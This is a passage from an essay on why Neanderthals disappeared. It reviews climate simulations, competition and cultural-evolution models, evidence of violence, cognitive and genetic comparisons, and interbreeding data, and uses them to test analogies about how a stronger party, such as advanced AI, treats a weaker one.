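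In *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) concluded that climate stress alone does not explain the Neanderthals' extinction. They modelled the habitats of Neanderthals and modern humans and found that excellent habitat persisted throughout the period. Several core regions, including southern Iberia for the Neanderthals, could have sustained people when the climate was bad and allowed them to spread again when it improved.

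Other simulations give climate a larger role. Archaeology Magazine describes a University of Cologne model of Iberia between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago. The researchers ran it under three scenarios, in which Neanderthals died out early, survived as a small population, or survived for a long time. In all three, the simulated Neanderthals were highly sensitive to swings between cold and warm climates, and in most runs they never met modern humans. Some Neanderthals in Iberia may therefore have died out without meeting modern humans, but a model of one peninsula cannot explain why Neanderthals disappeared everywhere from the Atlantic to Siberia.

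### Competition without fighting

Competitive exclusion is a result in ecology: two populations living on the same limited resources cannot coexist indefinitely if one uses them better. The standard equations are named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. With H for the number of modern humans in a region and N for the number of Neanderthals, they are:

dH/dt = r₁H × [1 − (H + aN)/K₁]

dN/dt = r₂N × [1 − (N + bH)/K₂]

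The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the numbers the region could feed if each species had it to itself, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when food is plentiful. The coefficients a and b measure how much the two species' food supplies overlap. If b is 1, an extra modern human uses up as much of the Neanderthals' food supply as an extra Neanderthal would. If b is 0, the two species live on different foods and do not affect each other.

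Suppose the overlap is complete, so a and b are both 1, and the region can feed 1,000 Neanderthals or 1,100 modern humans, perhaps because modern humans waste a little less of each carcass. Neanderthals increase only while the total population is below 1,000, but modern humans keep increasing until it reaches 1,100. When the total is 1,050, food is scarce enough that Neanderthals have slightly fewer births than deaths, while modern humans still have slightly more. Each additional modern human makes the shortage worse for Neanderthals. The only stable outcome is 1,100 modern humans and no Neanderthals, even if only ten modern humans arrive at first.

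How long this takes depends on the growth rates. For both species, the table uses the 0.8% annual growth rate that Vaesen and colleagues calculated. It starts with 10 modern humans and 990 Neanderthals.

| Modern humans' advantage in carrying capacity | Overlap (a and b) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Neanderthals die out after about 15,000 years |
| 25% | 1 | Neanderthals die out after about 6,400 years |
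| 10% | 0.8 | Both survive, with about 833 modern humans and 333 Neanderthals |

A 10% advantage is enough to cause extinction, but on its own it would take about twice as long as Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe. A larger advantage or faster growth would shorten the process. So would the risks that small populations face, which these equations leave out. For example, a bad year could wipe out the last few dozen Neanderthals in a region.

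The last row shows how much Neanderthals' survival depends on diet and habitat. With a 10% advantage, Neanderthals survive as long as b is below about 0.91, which means they needed only a modest share of food or land that modern humans did not also use.

Researchers disagree about whether the niches of Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped enough for one species to exclude the other. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined archaeological sites with climate simulations to estimate where each species could live during alternating cold and mild phases, and found that they exploited similar niches. Neanderthals retreated southwards during a mild phase, when the climate should have let them stay, and the team attributed the retreat to the expansion of modern humans. Burke and colleagues found subtle differences in the two species' preferred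 habitats, and think that competition for resources may not have been the primary cause of the extinction. Both teams could be partly right, since niche overlaps of 0.85 and 0.95 would both look like "similar niches" in the archaeological evidence but lead to opposite outcomes.

A newer study drops the assumption that modern humans were better at using the land. Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo published it as *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal* in Science Advances in November 2026. They estimated plant growth, the abundance of grazing animals and competition from other predators, and used these to calculate how many people each part of Europe could support. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* gives the study period as 55,000 to 27,000 years ago, in steps of a thousand years. The team then simulated bands of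 both species, which grew, moved, interacted and sometimes vanished as the landscape changed.

The team ran the simulation 15,520 times with different settings and grouped the results by the settings that best predicted the outcome. According to Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, 12,982 runs fell into one group, and Neanderthals died out in 98.2% of those, which is at least 82% of all runs. Rueda reports that Neanderthals died out in only 2% of the runs in which modern humans stayed few. With climate change alone, local groups disappeared and the Neanderthals' range shrank towards the west and south, but the species usually survived.

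These percentages depend on which settings the team chose to try, so they are not the odds that real Neanderthals faced. A team that had run more versions with few modern humans would have got fewer extinctions. The difference between the two kinds of run is more informative than either percentage.

Modern humans reached densities up to 25% higher than Neanderthals in the simulations, especially in central and eastern Europe. Yet the team states in the abstract of the 2025 preprint that the arrival of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely even if they had no selective advantage. Contact between groups mattered most. Neanderthals died out in 16% of runs when their bands moved a lot, and far more often when they moved little. Bands within reach of others could exchange members and recover after a bad period, which isolated bands often could not do. When modern humans settled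 on land that Neanderthals had temporarily lost, the Neanderthals could not return to it.

This would explain why Neanderthals recovered from the earlier collapse and not from the later one. It fits less well with the Belgian and French genomes, which indicate that Neanderthals there were in contact with one another about 45,000 years ago. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues think that this contact came in phases, when the climate allowed it, so it could have stopped in the few thousand years before Neanderthals disappeared. Nobody has yet sequenced enough of the last Neanderthals to know whether it did.

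On present evidence, modern humans most likely displaced a population that was already small and under pressure from the climate. The main reasons for thinking this are the simulations, the timing and the contrast with the earlier recovery. None of these is direct evidence of what happened when the two groups met.

### Evidence of violence

Very few bones raise the possibility that modern humans killed Neanderthals. The best-known case is Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan with a deep cut in one of his left ribs. The bone had begun to heal, so he did not die at once. In 2009 the anthropologist Steven Churchill and colleagues stabbed pig carcasses with copies of stone points, using different amounts of force, and compared the damage. The cut on Shanidar 3 looked most like damage from a light thrown weapon. Modern humans may have had such weapons at the time,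 while archaeologists generally associate Neanderthals with heavy thrusting spears. But Churchill's team could not rule out an accident or a stabbing by another Neanderthal, and it is not certain that modern humans were in the area when the man lived.

Evidence that people treated Neanderthals as prey is clearer at Goyet, but there is less reason to suspect modern humans. The cave contained 101 Neanderthal remains from at least six individuals, and marks on the broken bones suggest that someone butchered and ate them. The individuals whose sex and age Bossoms Mesa and colleagues could establish were women or adolescent girls, and two young boys, one of them newborn. None of those the researchers could compare were close relatives, and chemical traces in the bones indicate that the dead had not grown up locally. They may have been captives or victims of a raid, although whoever ate them did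 not necessarily kill them.

Modern humans, who were in northwestern Europe by then, could have been responsible. But if the Belgian bone tools are correctly dated, modern humans had not yet reached that area, and other Neanderthals are more likely to have been responsible. At Spy, also in Belgium, Neanderthals genetically very close to those at Goyet seem to have been deliberately buried, though some archaeologists question this. Different groups of Neanderthals may have treated the dead, or strangers, in very different ways.

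One doubtful spear wound and one cannibalised group are far too little evidence to support a theory of extermination, but they don't rule it out either. Archaeologists have the remains of only a tiny fraction of all Neanderthals, and a spear that passes through the stomach leaves no mark on bone.

### What each explanation would imply

If Neanderthals died out through bad luck, modern humans were bystanders, and the case is not evidence for or against the default-care claim. Much the same is true if the climate killed them. Sharing food in a bad winter can save a neighbouring band from starving, but we can't know whether modern humans ever did this for Neanderthals or refused to.

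Extermination would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would show that such close kinship did not restrain the people involved, at least when both groups wanted the same land.

Displacement is harder to interpret because it requires no hostility, and the equations above contain no term for violence or dislike. In the version with a 25% advantage, the Neanderthal population shrinks by at most 0.2% a year, so a band of 25 would lose at most one person every 20 years. Nobody alive at the time could have recognised this as an extinction, so it cannot show that modern humans knew what was happening and did not care. The same would be true of an epidemic that modern humans unknowingly brought with them, which some researchers have proposed.

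Kindness between individuals would not have been enough to prevent displacement. A modern human family could have shared meat with its Neanderthal neighbours and still settled in the next valley and raised children there, occupying land that the neighbours' descendants would need after the next cold spell. To protect the Neanderthals, modern humans would have had to notice a decline lasting hundreds of generations and leave good hunting grounds empty because of it. Displacement therefore counts against the more demanding form of the default-care claim, that the stronger party will give up something substantial to keep the weaker one from dying out, but it gives almost no evidence about whether modern humans felt any sympathy.

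This explanation also best supports Grunewald's comparison with AI, which requires competition for the same resources and no wish to harm anyone. But the comparison assumes that modern humans were the stronger party. The latest simulations suggest that they could have displaced Neanderthals with no advantage beyond arriving in larger numbers. If so, it is not obvious that they were more capable in any other way.

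## Whether the hominins who disappeared were less capable

Specialists disagree about whether modern humans had any advantage over Neanderthals in intelligence, technology or social life. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate from 0 to 6 how much various factors contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

| Factor | Mean score | Standard deviation |
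|---|---|---|
| Population size | 4.44 | 1.36 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.19 | 1.83 |
| Economic advantages | 2.63 | 1.80 |
| Technological advantages | 2.60 | 1.88 |
| Cognitive advantages | 2.19 | 1.81 |
| Physical advantages | 1.51 | 1.56 |

The large standard deviations mean that some respondents thought modern humans' advantages were decisive and others thought they hardly mattered. But these are opinions about causes, so someone who thought Neanderthals were less intelligent could still give cognition a low score if they believed Neanderthals would have died out anyway because there were so few of them.

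Some researchers have accused each other of letting politics shape their conclusions. To check for this, the survey asked respondents about social hierarchy and the moral status of animals, and their answers had no meaningful link to their views on Neanderthals. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* describes a double standard that may matter more, in which researchers assume modern humans had an ability until it is disproved, but assume Neanderthals lacked it until it is proved. Because so much of the evidence is missing, these starting assumptions can determine what researchers conclude.

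### Brains and genes

Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so if Neanderthals were less intelligent, the reason would have to be a difference in how their brains developed or worked. The best-known candidate is the gene TKTL1. In nearly everyone alive, the protein it makes differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (Pinson, Xing and colleagues, 2022) compared the two versions in animals and in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. The modern version led to more basal radial glia, cells that produce many of the neurons in the neocortex. The team concluded that modern humans produced more neurons in the frontal neocortex than Neanderthals did.

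Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, objected that some living people have the supposedly Neanderthal version of TKTL1. Pinson, Maricic and Zeberg (2023) replied, in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, that this was already known and that these people show no obvious effects. They stood by their results for the developing brain and treated the consequences for adults as a separate question.

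Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) looked for such consequences in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*. They found 62 people with the archaic version among about 450,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and the size and thickness of their frontal cortex mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar non-carriers. The gene is on the X chromosome, so male carriers have only the archaic version. Four of the nine male carriers in the education comparison had a degree.

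Five brain scans could easily miss a modest effect, and these people have the archaic version in an otherwise modern genome. But if this one change had made a large difference to human intelligence, the carriers should have stood out.

TKTL1 is also only one gene. According to *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?*, just under 100 amino acid changes and about 30,000 other DNA changes separate all or nearly all modern humans from archaic ones. Many small effects could add up to a large one. However, Molz and colleagues checked 37 positions where geneticists thought everyone alive had the modern version, and found people with the archaic version at 17 of them. A genetic difference in intelligence is still possible, but nobody has shown that there was one.

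### Tools, fire, hunting and ornaments

In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) examined 11 explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, most of which rest on some form of modern human superiority, and found that the archaeology did not adequately support any of them. They compared Neanderthals with modern humans who lived in Africa and southwestern Asia between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. Archaeologists used to compare Neanderthals with the modern humans who later painted caves and carved figurines in Europe, which can mistake later cultural developments for greater intelligence.

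Both Neanderthals and modern humans used fire in making tools. Modern humans in South Africa were heating stone to make it easier to work by about 72,000 years ago, and possibly much earlier, which some researchers took as a sign of superior intelligence. But Neanderthals in Italy were using birch pitch to glue stone flakes to handles about 200,000 years ago. To make the pitch, they had to heat bark to between 340 and 400°C while keeping oxygen out. They had no pottery, and Villa and Roebroeks say it is still unclear how they managed it.

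Neanderthals were also skilled at hunting large animals, and at several sites they ate birds, rabbits, aquatic foods and plants as well. Modern humans, however, may have invented the bow or the spear-thrower in South Africa before 60,000 years ago, which would have let them kill from further away. Villa and Roebroeks accept that this is possible but found no solid evidence for it.

Several distinct toolmaking traditions in Neanderthal Europe lasted about 30,000 years each, contrary to the common claim that Neanderthals made the same tools for 200,000 years. Two famous South African traditions, made by our own species, seemed to have lasted under 10,000 years, but newer, disputed dates from one site suggest they lasted much longer. The tradition that followed them lasted about 20,000 years. By this measure, neither species changed its tools quickly.

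Burials and ornaments are harder to interpret. Modern humans in what is now Israel buried their dead and used pigments and ornaments between 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. Neanderthals used pigments and seem to have worn eagle claws, and they may have buried their dead at places such as Spy. The longest-running dispute is about whether Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian, a style of tools found in France and northern Spain. At one French cave, the Grotte du Renne at Arcy-sur-Cure, these tools were found with bone tools and ornaments. Gravina, Bachellerie and colleagues (2018) point out that only two sites link the Châtelperronian to Neanderthal bones, and they reject the link at one of them in *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association at La Roche-à-Pierrot, Saint-Césaire*. But *The intrusive nature of the Châtelperronian in the Iberian Peninsula* cites ancient proteins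 from the other site, Arcy-sur-Cure, as evidence that Neanderthals made it.

Even if Neanderthals made the ornaments, they may have copied them from modern humans. Copying would still show that they could learn to make such things and wanted to. Villa and Roebroeks note that Neanderthals used pigments, ornaments and specialised bone tools before modern humans arrived.

Villa and Roebroeks's review is convincing about what Neanderthals could do, but less convincing as evidence that the two species were equally capable, because differences in language or planning might leave no archaeological trace. They also acknowledge that bladelets (small stone blades) and several other things found occasionally at Neanderthal sites become much more common later. They see this as a difference in frequency, not competence. But frequency matters for capability in the sense used here, since a technique helps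 a population more if most people know it than if a few do.

All the hominins of the time controlled fire, made stone tools and lived in groups, according to *Functional Analyses of Transcription Factor Binding Sites*. The clearest difference came later, when only modern humans developed rapidly changing technology and figurative art and spread across wide stretches of sea. Much of this happened after the Neanderthals had disappeared, so it is unclear how much of an advantage modern humans had when they met the Neanderthals.

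Modern humans did not always have the advantage over Neanderthals. They lived in the eastern Mediterranean until about 80,000 years ago, but the only hominin fossils from there between 80,000 and 47,000 years ago are Neanderthal. Nobody knows whether Neanderthals drove the modern humans out, but a clearly superior species should have found it easier to stay.

### How a small cultural advantage could grow

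Two populations with equal abilities can end up with very different cultures. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture to the standard equations for competition. In the model, a larger population innovates more, and innovations allow the same land to support more people. A population can therefore settle at either a small size with a simple culture or a large size with a rich one.

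Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, developed a version that counts the people who have a useful skill, such as making bladelets. Newborns acquire the skill if the random member of their population they learn from has it. Skilled people lose it at a rate γ, and unskilled people work it out for themselves at a rate δ. The skilled share of the population settles at:

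θ = δ/(γ + δ)

The carrying capacity, which was fixed in the earlier equations, now depends on the number of skilled people. It is M_low when that number is below a threshold, Z*, and jumps to M_high when the number reaches Z*.

Suppose that γ and δ are equal, so half of each population is skilled. A region can feed 500 people of either species, or 1,000 if at least 300 of them are skilled. A population of 500 stays at that size because it has only 250 skilled people, while a population of 1,000 has 500 and can sustain itself. If a Neanderthal population of 500 meets a modern human population of 1,000, the Neanderthals die out when the overlap in food supply is greater than M_low/M_high, which is 0.5 here. The modern humans in this example survive because they started with at least 300 skilled people, and they are no better than the Neanderthals at learning, hunting or raising children.

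Gilpin and colleagues found that even a small group of modern humans could displace a larger local population of Neanderthals if the group arrived with a richer culture and the Neanderthal population was not too large. Displacement was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, because a small group cannot maintain a rich culture for long and has to grow before it loses what it knows. It was also more likely if a richer culture made modern humans stronger competitors, as well as letting the land feed more of them.

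The version by Wakano and colleagues also models the two species' movement across a landscape. In this model, modern humans first spread thinly, with few skilled people, and would leave little for archaeologists to find. The cultural difference can then cause a second, denser wave. The two species live alongside each other for a long time unless they need almost exactly the same resources.

These models show that equally intelligent species can have very unequal outcomes, but they don't explain why modern humans were the ones with the richer culture. They also leave out learning between the species, which could have brought Neanderthals over the threshold too. The link between population and culture is also uncertain, since a study of recent hunter-gatherers found no correlation between a group's size and how many types of tools it used. Wakano and colleagues reply that those groups may all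 have been in just one of the two states. If so, the theory is difficult to test on living people.

### Trade and social networks

Modern humans may instead have been better organised. *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005) proposes that trade and specialisation were enough to give them the advantage. According to The Economist's account, quoted in *economist human evolution* (Hayward, 2005), the paper's model gives both species the same average abilities. The best modern human hunters then hunt full time, while the others make clothes and tools and trade with them.

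Suppose a good hunter brings home 6 kg of meat from a full day's hunting and a poor one 2 kg, and both spend half their time making clothes and tools. Together they get 4 kg a day. If they specialize and trade, with the good hunter hunting all day and the poor one making all the clothes and tools, they get 6 kg and just as many clothes and tools, as long as they are equally good at making them. In the economists' model, the extra meat leads to more births, and the growing number of modern humans leaves less game for the Neanderthals. Trade could make up for modern humans being less efficient hunters than Neanderthals.

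The model shows that trade could have been enough, but the evidence that only modern humans traded is weak. According to Newswise, the economists pointed to materials that early modern humans in Europe got from far away, but some of their examples come from the Gravettians, who lived after the Neanderthals disappeared. Villa and Roebroeks found that Neanderthals and African modern humans of the same period moved stone over similar distances, and that archaeologists can rarely tell whether people traded a stone or carried it themselves.

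The archaeologists Steven Kuhn and Mary Stiner made a related argument about the division of labour between men and women. *Stone Age Role Revolution*, by Bower, reports that they think this division, with men hunting while women and children gathered plants, emerged among modern humans about 40,000 years ago. They trace it to the rich resources of the African tropics, where the species evolved, so on their account modern humans owed this advantage to geography. Like this division of labour, the trade in the economists' model is among modern humans, so it has no direct bearing on whether AI systems would trade with humans.

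Connections between groups could have helped even without trade, because a band in trouble could turn to its neighbours. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, a study led by Ariane Burke, used its maps of good habitat to reconstruct networks of regions for Neanderthals and modern humans. The Neanderthal network was relatively weak in southeastern Europe, which would have left groups there more exposed to bad luck and to absorption by modern humans. In western Europe, modern humans may have played a more active part in the Neanderthals' disappearance, because their range overlapped with the core regions on which Neanderthals depended.

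These networks show which regions people could have moved between, not whether they did. Not all Neanderthals were isolated. *Genomes of Europe's Last Neanderthals Analyzed* (Archaeology, 2026) reports that the genome of one late Neanderthal from Les Cottés in France has links to groups outside western Europe. Weaker connections could also result from living in small numbers across a cold continent, so they need not mean that Neanderthals were worse at getting along with strangers.

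### Denisovans and the smaller hominins

Researchers know almost nothing about what Denisovans could do. Their genomes and few bones cannot show how they hunted or whether they could talk. They presumably controlled fire and made stone tools, like other hominins of the time. They also lived on the Tibetan Plateau, so they could cope with cold and thin air, though some of that ability may have been physical. There is no good reason to rank them above or below Neanderthals.

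*Homo floresiensis* had a very small brain, so it is a more plausible example of a large gap in ability, but there is no evidence that modern humans ever met it.

### A contest between near-equals

A slight advantage in culture or organisation could have decided which species survived, so the Neanderthals' disappearance does not mean that they were much less capable than modern humans. In simulations from *Living on the edge* (Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues, 2019), a 2.7% fall in the birth rate of the youngest mothers raised the chance that Neanderthals would drop below 5,000 people within 10,000 years from 26% to 53%.

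Villa and Roebroeks compare the Neanderthals' disappearance to the spread of farming into Europe from about 7,500 years ago. Farmers from the Near East displaced many of the local hunter-gatherers, but nobody attributes this to the hunter-gatherers being less intelligent. The two groups coexisted for thousands of years in some places. The Neanderthals may likewise have faced newcomers with similar minds but greater numbers and perhaps a more productive way of life.

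If the hominins who disappeared were about as capable as modern humans, their fate is a poor guide to what happens when one side is far more capable, which is the situation Bostrom and Russell worry about. It also doesn't show whether a stronger party would accommodate a weaker one once it could easily do so, because modern humans 45,000 years ago lived in small bands themselves and needed the same game.

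The great apes are a better test because they are less capable than humans. Gorillas can't make pitch or stop humans who are determined to clear a forest. Unlike the people who met Neanderthals, people today know that the apes are declining and can choose to act.

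## Interbreeding and what survives of an absorbed population

Modern humans had children with Neanderthals and Denisovans, and most people alive today descend from some of those children. Some researchers think the Neanderthals disappeared largely because modern humans absorbed them, with their descendants being born into the modern human population rather than a separate Neanderthal one. That would be a gentler end than extermination, and some people in the AI industry hope for a similar union between humans and machines. Whether absorption would be a good end depends on what it preserves of the absorbed population.

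### Detecting and dating interbreeding

Geneticists detect interbreeding by looking for an imbalance. They pick out places in the genome where a Neanderthal has a different DNA letter from the apes, and compare an African and a non-African person at those places. The Neanderthal line separated before those two people's lines did, so without interbreeding each of them should match the Neanderthal equally often. The usual measure is:

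D = (n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of places where only the non-African matches the Neanderthal, and n₂ is the number where only the African does. The result is reliably above zero.

Interbreeding is not the only possible reason. If the ancestral population in Africa was already divided, the ancestors of non-Africans may simply have been closer to the ancestors of Neanderthals. Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, used the length of the shared stretches of DNA to choose between the two explanations. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human inherits one complete set of Neanderthal chromosomes. In later generations, matching chromosomes swap pieces, which breaks the Neanderthal DNA into ever shorter segments. After t generations their average length is about:

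L = 100/t centimorgans

In humans, a centimorgan is roughly a million DNA letters. Segments should average 1.25 centimorgans after 80 generations but only about 0.06 after 1,600. DNA shared since before the Neanderthal line separated would be in far smaller pieces. Sankararaman and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals last contributed DNA to the ancestors of Europeans between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago, which is much too recent for a divided African population to explain the shared DNA.

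Ancient genomes give narrower dates, because people who lived soon after the interbreeding still had long segments of Neanderthal DNA. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) studied modern humans who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. Their segments indicate that the interbreeding happened 56 to 98 generations earlier, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years a generation. Adding this to the radiocarbon date of one Ranis individual, 43,400 to 46,580 years ago, puts the interbreeding at 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

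A second, more recent episode of interbreeding would also have left some unusually long segments of Neanderthal DNA. The people at Ranis and Zlatý kůň had none of these long segments, although they lived in Europe at the same time as Neanderthals.

A larger study, *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, compared 300 genomes, 59 of them from people who lived between 45,000 and 2,000 years ago (Max Planck Society, *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event*, 2024). It traced the vast majority of Neanderthal DNA in living people to a single long period of mixing, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago.

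### How much DNA passed between the groups

Neanderthal DNA makes up about 1–2% of the genome of most people outside Africa, according to the Max Planck Society, while Sümer and colleagues give 2–3%. Denisovan DNA is much less evenly spread. *Human Genetic Research in Wallacea and Sahul* puts the share at about 2–6% in populations east of Wallace's Line, which runs through Indonesia, and reports only traces in South and East Asia. Papuans have up to about 5%, according to *Introgressed mitochondrial fragments from archaic hominins alter nuclear genome function*. The Ayta of the Philippines have the highest known share, 30–40% more than Papuans, according to *The Peopling and Migration History of the Natives in Peninsular Malaysia*. The Ayta's ancestors probably interbred with Denisovans separately from the Papuans' ancestors, and Papuans have DNA from two distinct Denisovan-like groups, so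 modern humans mixed with Denisovans several times.

Neanderthals and Denisovans also mixed with each other. Slon and colleagues (2018), in *The genome of the offspring of a Neanderthal mother*, sequenced a bone fragment from Denisova Cave in Siberia that came from someone with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father, who had some Neanderthal ancestry himself. Geneticists had sequenced so few archaic hominins by then that finding a first-generation child among them suggests mixing was common when the two groups met. They may not have met often, since their ranges were mostly separate, as *Neandertal mother, Denisovan father* (2018) points out.

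It is harder to tell how often modern humans and Neanderthals had children together. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* (Neves and Serva, 2012) presents a model that best fits the DNA of living people when the two groups exchange one pair of individuals every 77 generations, or about 2,200 years, though more frequent exchanges could also fit. The model gives both groups equal fitness, but natural selection removed much of the Neanderthal DNA, so the groups probably mixed more often than that.

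DNA had also passed from the modern human line to Neanderthals, long before the main expansion out of Africa. Li, Comi and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*, estimate that it came in two waves and made up 2.5–3.7% of Neanderthal ancestry. Reich uses a somewhat higher figure, 5%, for his hypothesis about Neanderthal origins.

### What happened to the inherited DNA

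The first mixed generations had much more Neanderthal DNA than people do now. According to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026), it may have made up 6–10% of their genome and then fallen rapidly within 10 to 20 generations. Because Neanderthals were few, slightly harmful mutations could become common among them by chance. People who inherited more of these mutations had fewer surviving children. Selection is more efficient in a larger population, so modern humans lost many of the mutations soon after acquiring them.

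Some large regions of the genome, called deserts, contain no Neanderthal DNA in living people. Sümer and colleagues looked at five of them. The Ranis genomes have no Neanderthal DNA in any of the five, and the Zlatý kůň genome has one segment in one of them, so most of the deserts must have formed within about 80 generations. This pattern suggests a biological cause. If people had only shunned the children of mixed couples, Neanderthal DNA would have declined across the whole genome instead of disappearing from the same few regions.

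A few variants were useful and became common, including some that affect immunity, skin colour and metabolism. The best-known example is a Denisovan variant of the gene EPAS1, which helps the body cope with thin air. Almost 90% of Tibetans have it, compared with 9% of Han Chinese, according to *Neandertal mother, Denisovan father*.

Different people have different pieces of Neanderthal DNA, so together they preserve far more than 2% of the Neanderthal genome. In 2014 the geneticists Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey pieced together about a fifth of it from 665 living Europeans and East Asians. In 2020 Laurits Skov and colleagues found archaic segments, mostly Neanderthal, covering 38–48% of the genome they could examine in 27,566 Icelanders. But these pieces come from many Neanderthals and could not be assembled into the genome of any individual who ever lived. Some Neanderthal groups also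 contributed more than others. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the Neanderthal DNA in living people is closer to the Vindija Neanderthal from Croatia than to the Goyet woman from Belgium, so most of the mixing probably took place outside northwestern Europe.

Neanderthal ancestry in Europe fell further more than 30,000 years after the last Neanderthals, when early farmers with less of it spread across the continent. Tsoupas and colleagues compared 102 European hunter-gatherers, who had an average of 2.42% Neanderthal ancestry, with 613 early farmers, who had 2.08%. In both groups the share rises from the southeast of the continent to the northwest. The team simulated the two groups' expansions from different starting points. When hunter-gatherers entered from the southeast, 90% of simulations produced this gradient among them, compared with 3% when they started from Iberia. The farmers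 then acquired a similar gradient by having children with the hunter-gatherers. The simulations could reproduce these patterns without natural selection, but only with strong barriers to interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans.

### Who had children with whom

Living people have very little Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome. Neanderthal variants there may have been harmful, or most interbreeding may have been between Neanderthal men and modern human women. Women pass an X chromosome to all their children and men only to their daughters, so these pairings would have passed on relatively few Neanderthal X chromosomes.

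Platt, Harris and Tishkoff (2026), in *Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased*, tested these explanations on the modern human DNA that Neanderthals had acquired about 250,000 years ago. They found 62% more of it on Neanderthals' X chromosomes than on their other chromosomes, relative to an even spread. Platt and Tishkoff (2026), in *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation*, explain why this favours a bias in mating as the explanation. If the two species' X chromosomes had been incompatible, Neanderthals should have lost modern human DNA from theirs. If Neanderthal X chromosomes had been full of harmful mutations, Neanderthals should have kept the modern human replacements mainly in the parts of the chromosome that matter most to the body. Instead, the excess was mainly between genes.

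The children of a Neanderthal father and a modern human mother get two-thirds of their X chromosomes from her, and half of their other chromosomes. Even if every modern human who joined the Neanderthals was a woman, a single episode of mixing would therefore produce an excess of only a third. The sex bias would probably have had to continue in later generations to explain the 62% excess, and Platt, Harris and Tishkoff think a lasting preference in mating is a simpler explanation than migration alone.

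This evidence is not conclusive. Reich notes that four other chromosomes have more modern human ancestry than the X, and that the methods for detecting this ancestry miss much of it, probably at different rates on different chromosomes. The team also had only three Neanderthal genomes, and its main evidence concerns a much earlier encounter than the one that left Neanderthal DNA in people today.

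Even a secure finding would not show whether these matings were friendly or forced. In population genetics, "mate preference" means only that some pairings produced more children than chance would predict. Modern human women might have chosen Neanderthal partners, married into Neanderthal groups as part of an alliance, or been captives. In Scientific American's *Neanderthal and human interbreeding tended to follow a specific pattern*, Tishkoff said that one can only speculate about the reason. Interbreeding is poor evidence of goodwill, because raids can also produce children. However, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study suggests that interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans occurred mostly* (2026), the archaeologist Juan Manuel Jiménez Arenas took the result as a sign that interaction had prevailed over extermination.

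### Could interbreeding have ended the Neanderthals?

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, showed mathematically that it could have. They imagine Neanderthal groups of constant size that small parties of modern humans join from time to time. Each party replaces a fraction x of the group's breeding members, and everyone then has children together. After j episodes, the remaining Neanderthal share of the group's genes is:

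q = (1 − x)ʲ

Suppose two modern humans join a group with 100 breeding members, so x is 0.02. One such episode leaves 98% of the group's DNA Neanderthal, and the next leaves 98% of that.

| Episodes | Neanderthal share remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 200 | 1.8% |

Amadei and colleagues define almost complete replacement as the point where, at any given place in the genome, 99% of people have two modern human copies. With x at 0.02 and one episode every 50 years, reaching that point takes about 262 episodes, or roughly 13,000 years. They found that values of x between 0.008 and 0.08 would produce almost complete replacement in 10,000 to 30,000 years, with neither species having an advantage. For it to happen within the 7,000 years that the two species shared Europe, about 3.7% of each group would have to be replaced every 50 years.

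"Dilution" is a slightly misleading name for this process, because the model includes some displacement. The Neanderthal share falls in the model because newcomers, a couple of people at a time, take the places of existing members, who must have died, moved away or stopped having children. Interbreeding alone reshuffles genes without reducing that share.

The genomes of late Neanderthals are a serious problem for the model. If modern humans were steadily joining Neanderthal groups, the last Neanderthals should have had plenty of modern human DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested ten from Belgium and France for segments of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan, which recent mixing should have left. The longest candidate they found was 0.41 centimorgans. Researchers now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none shows recent modern human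 ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern humans with sequenced genomes who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry.

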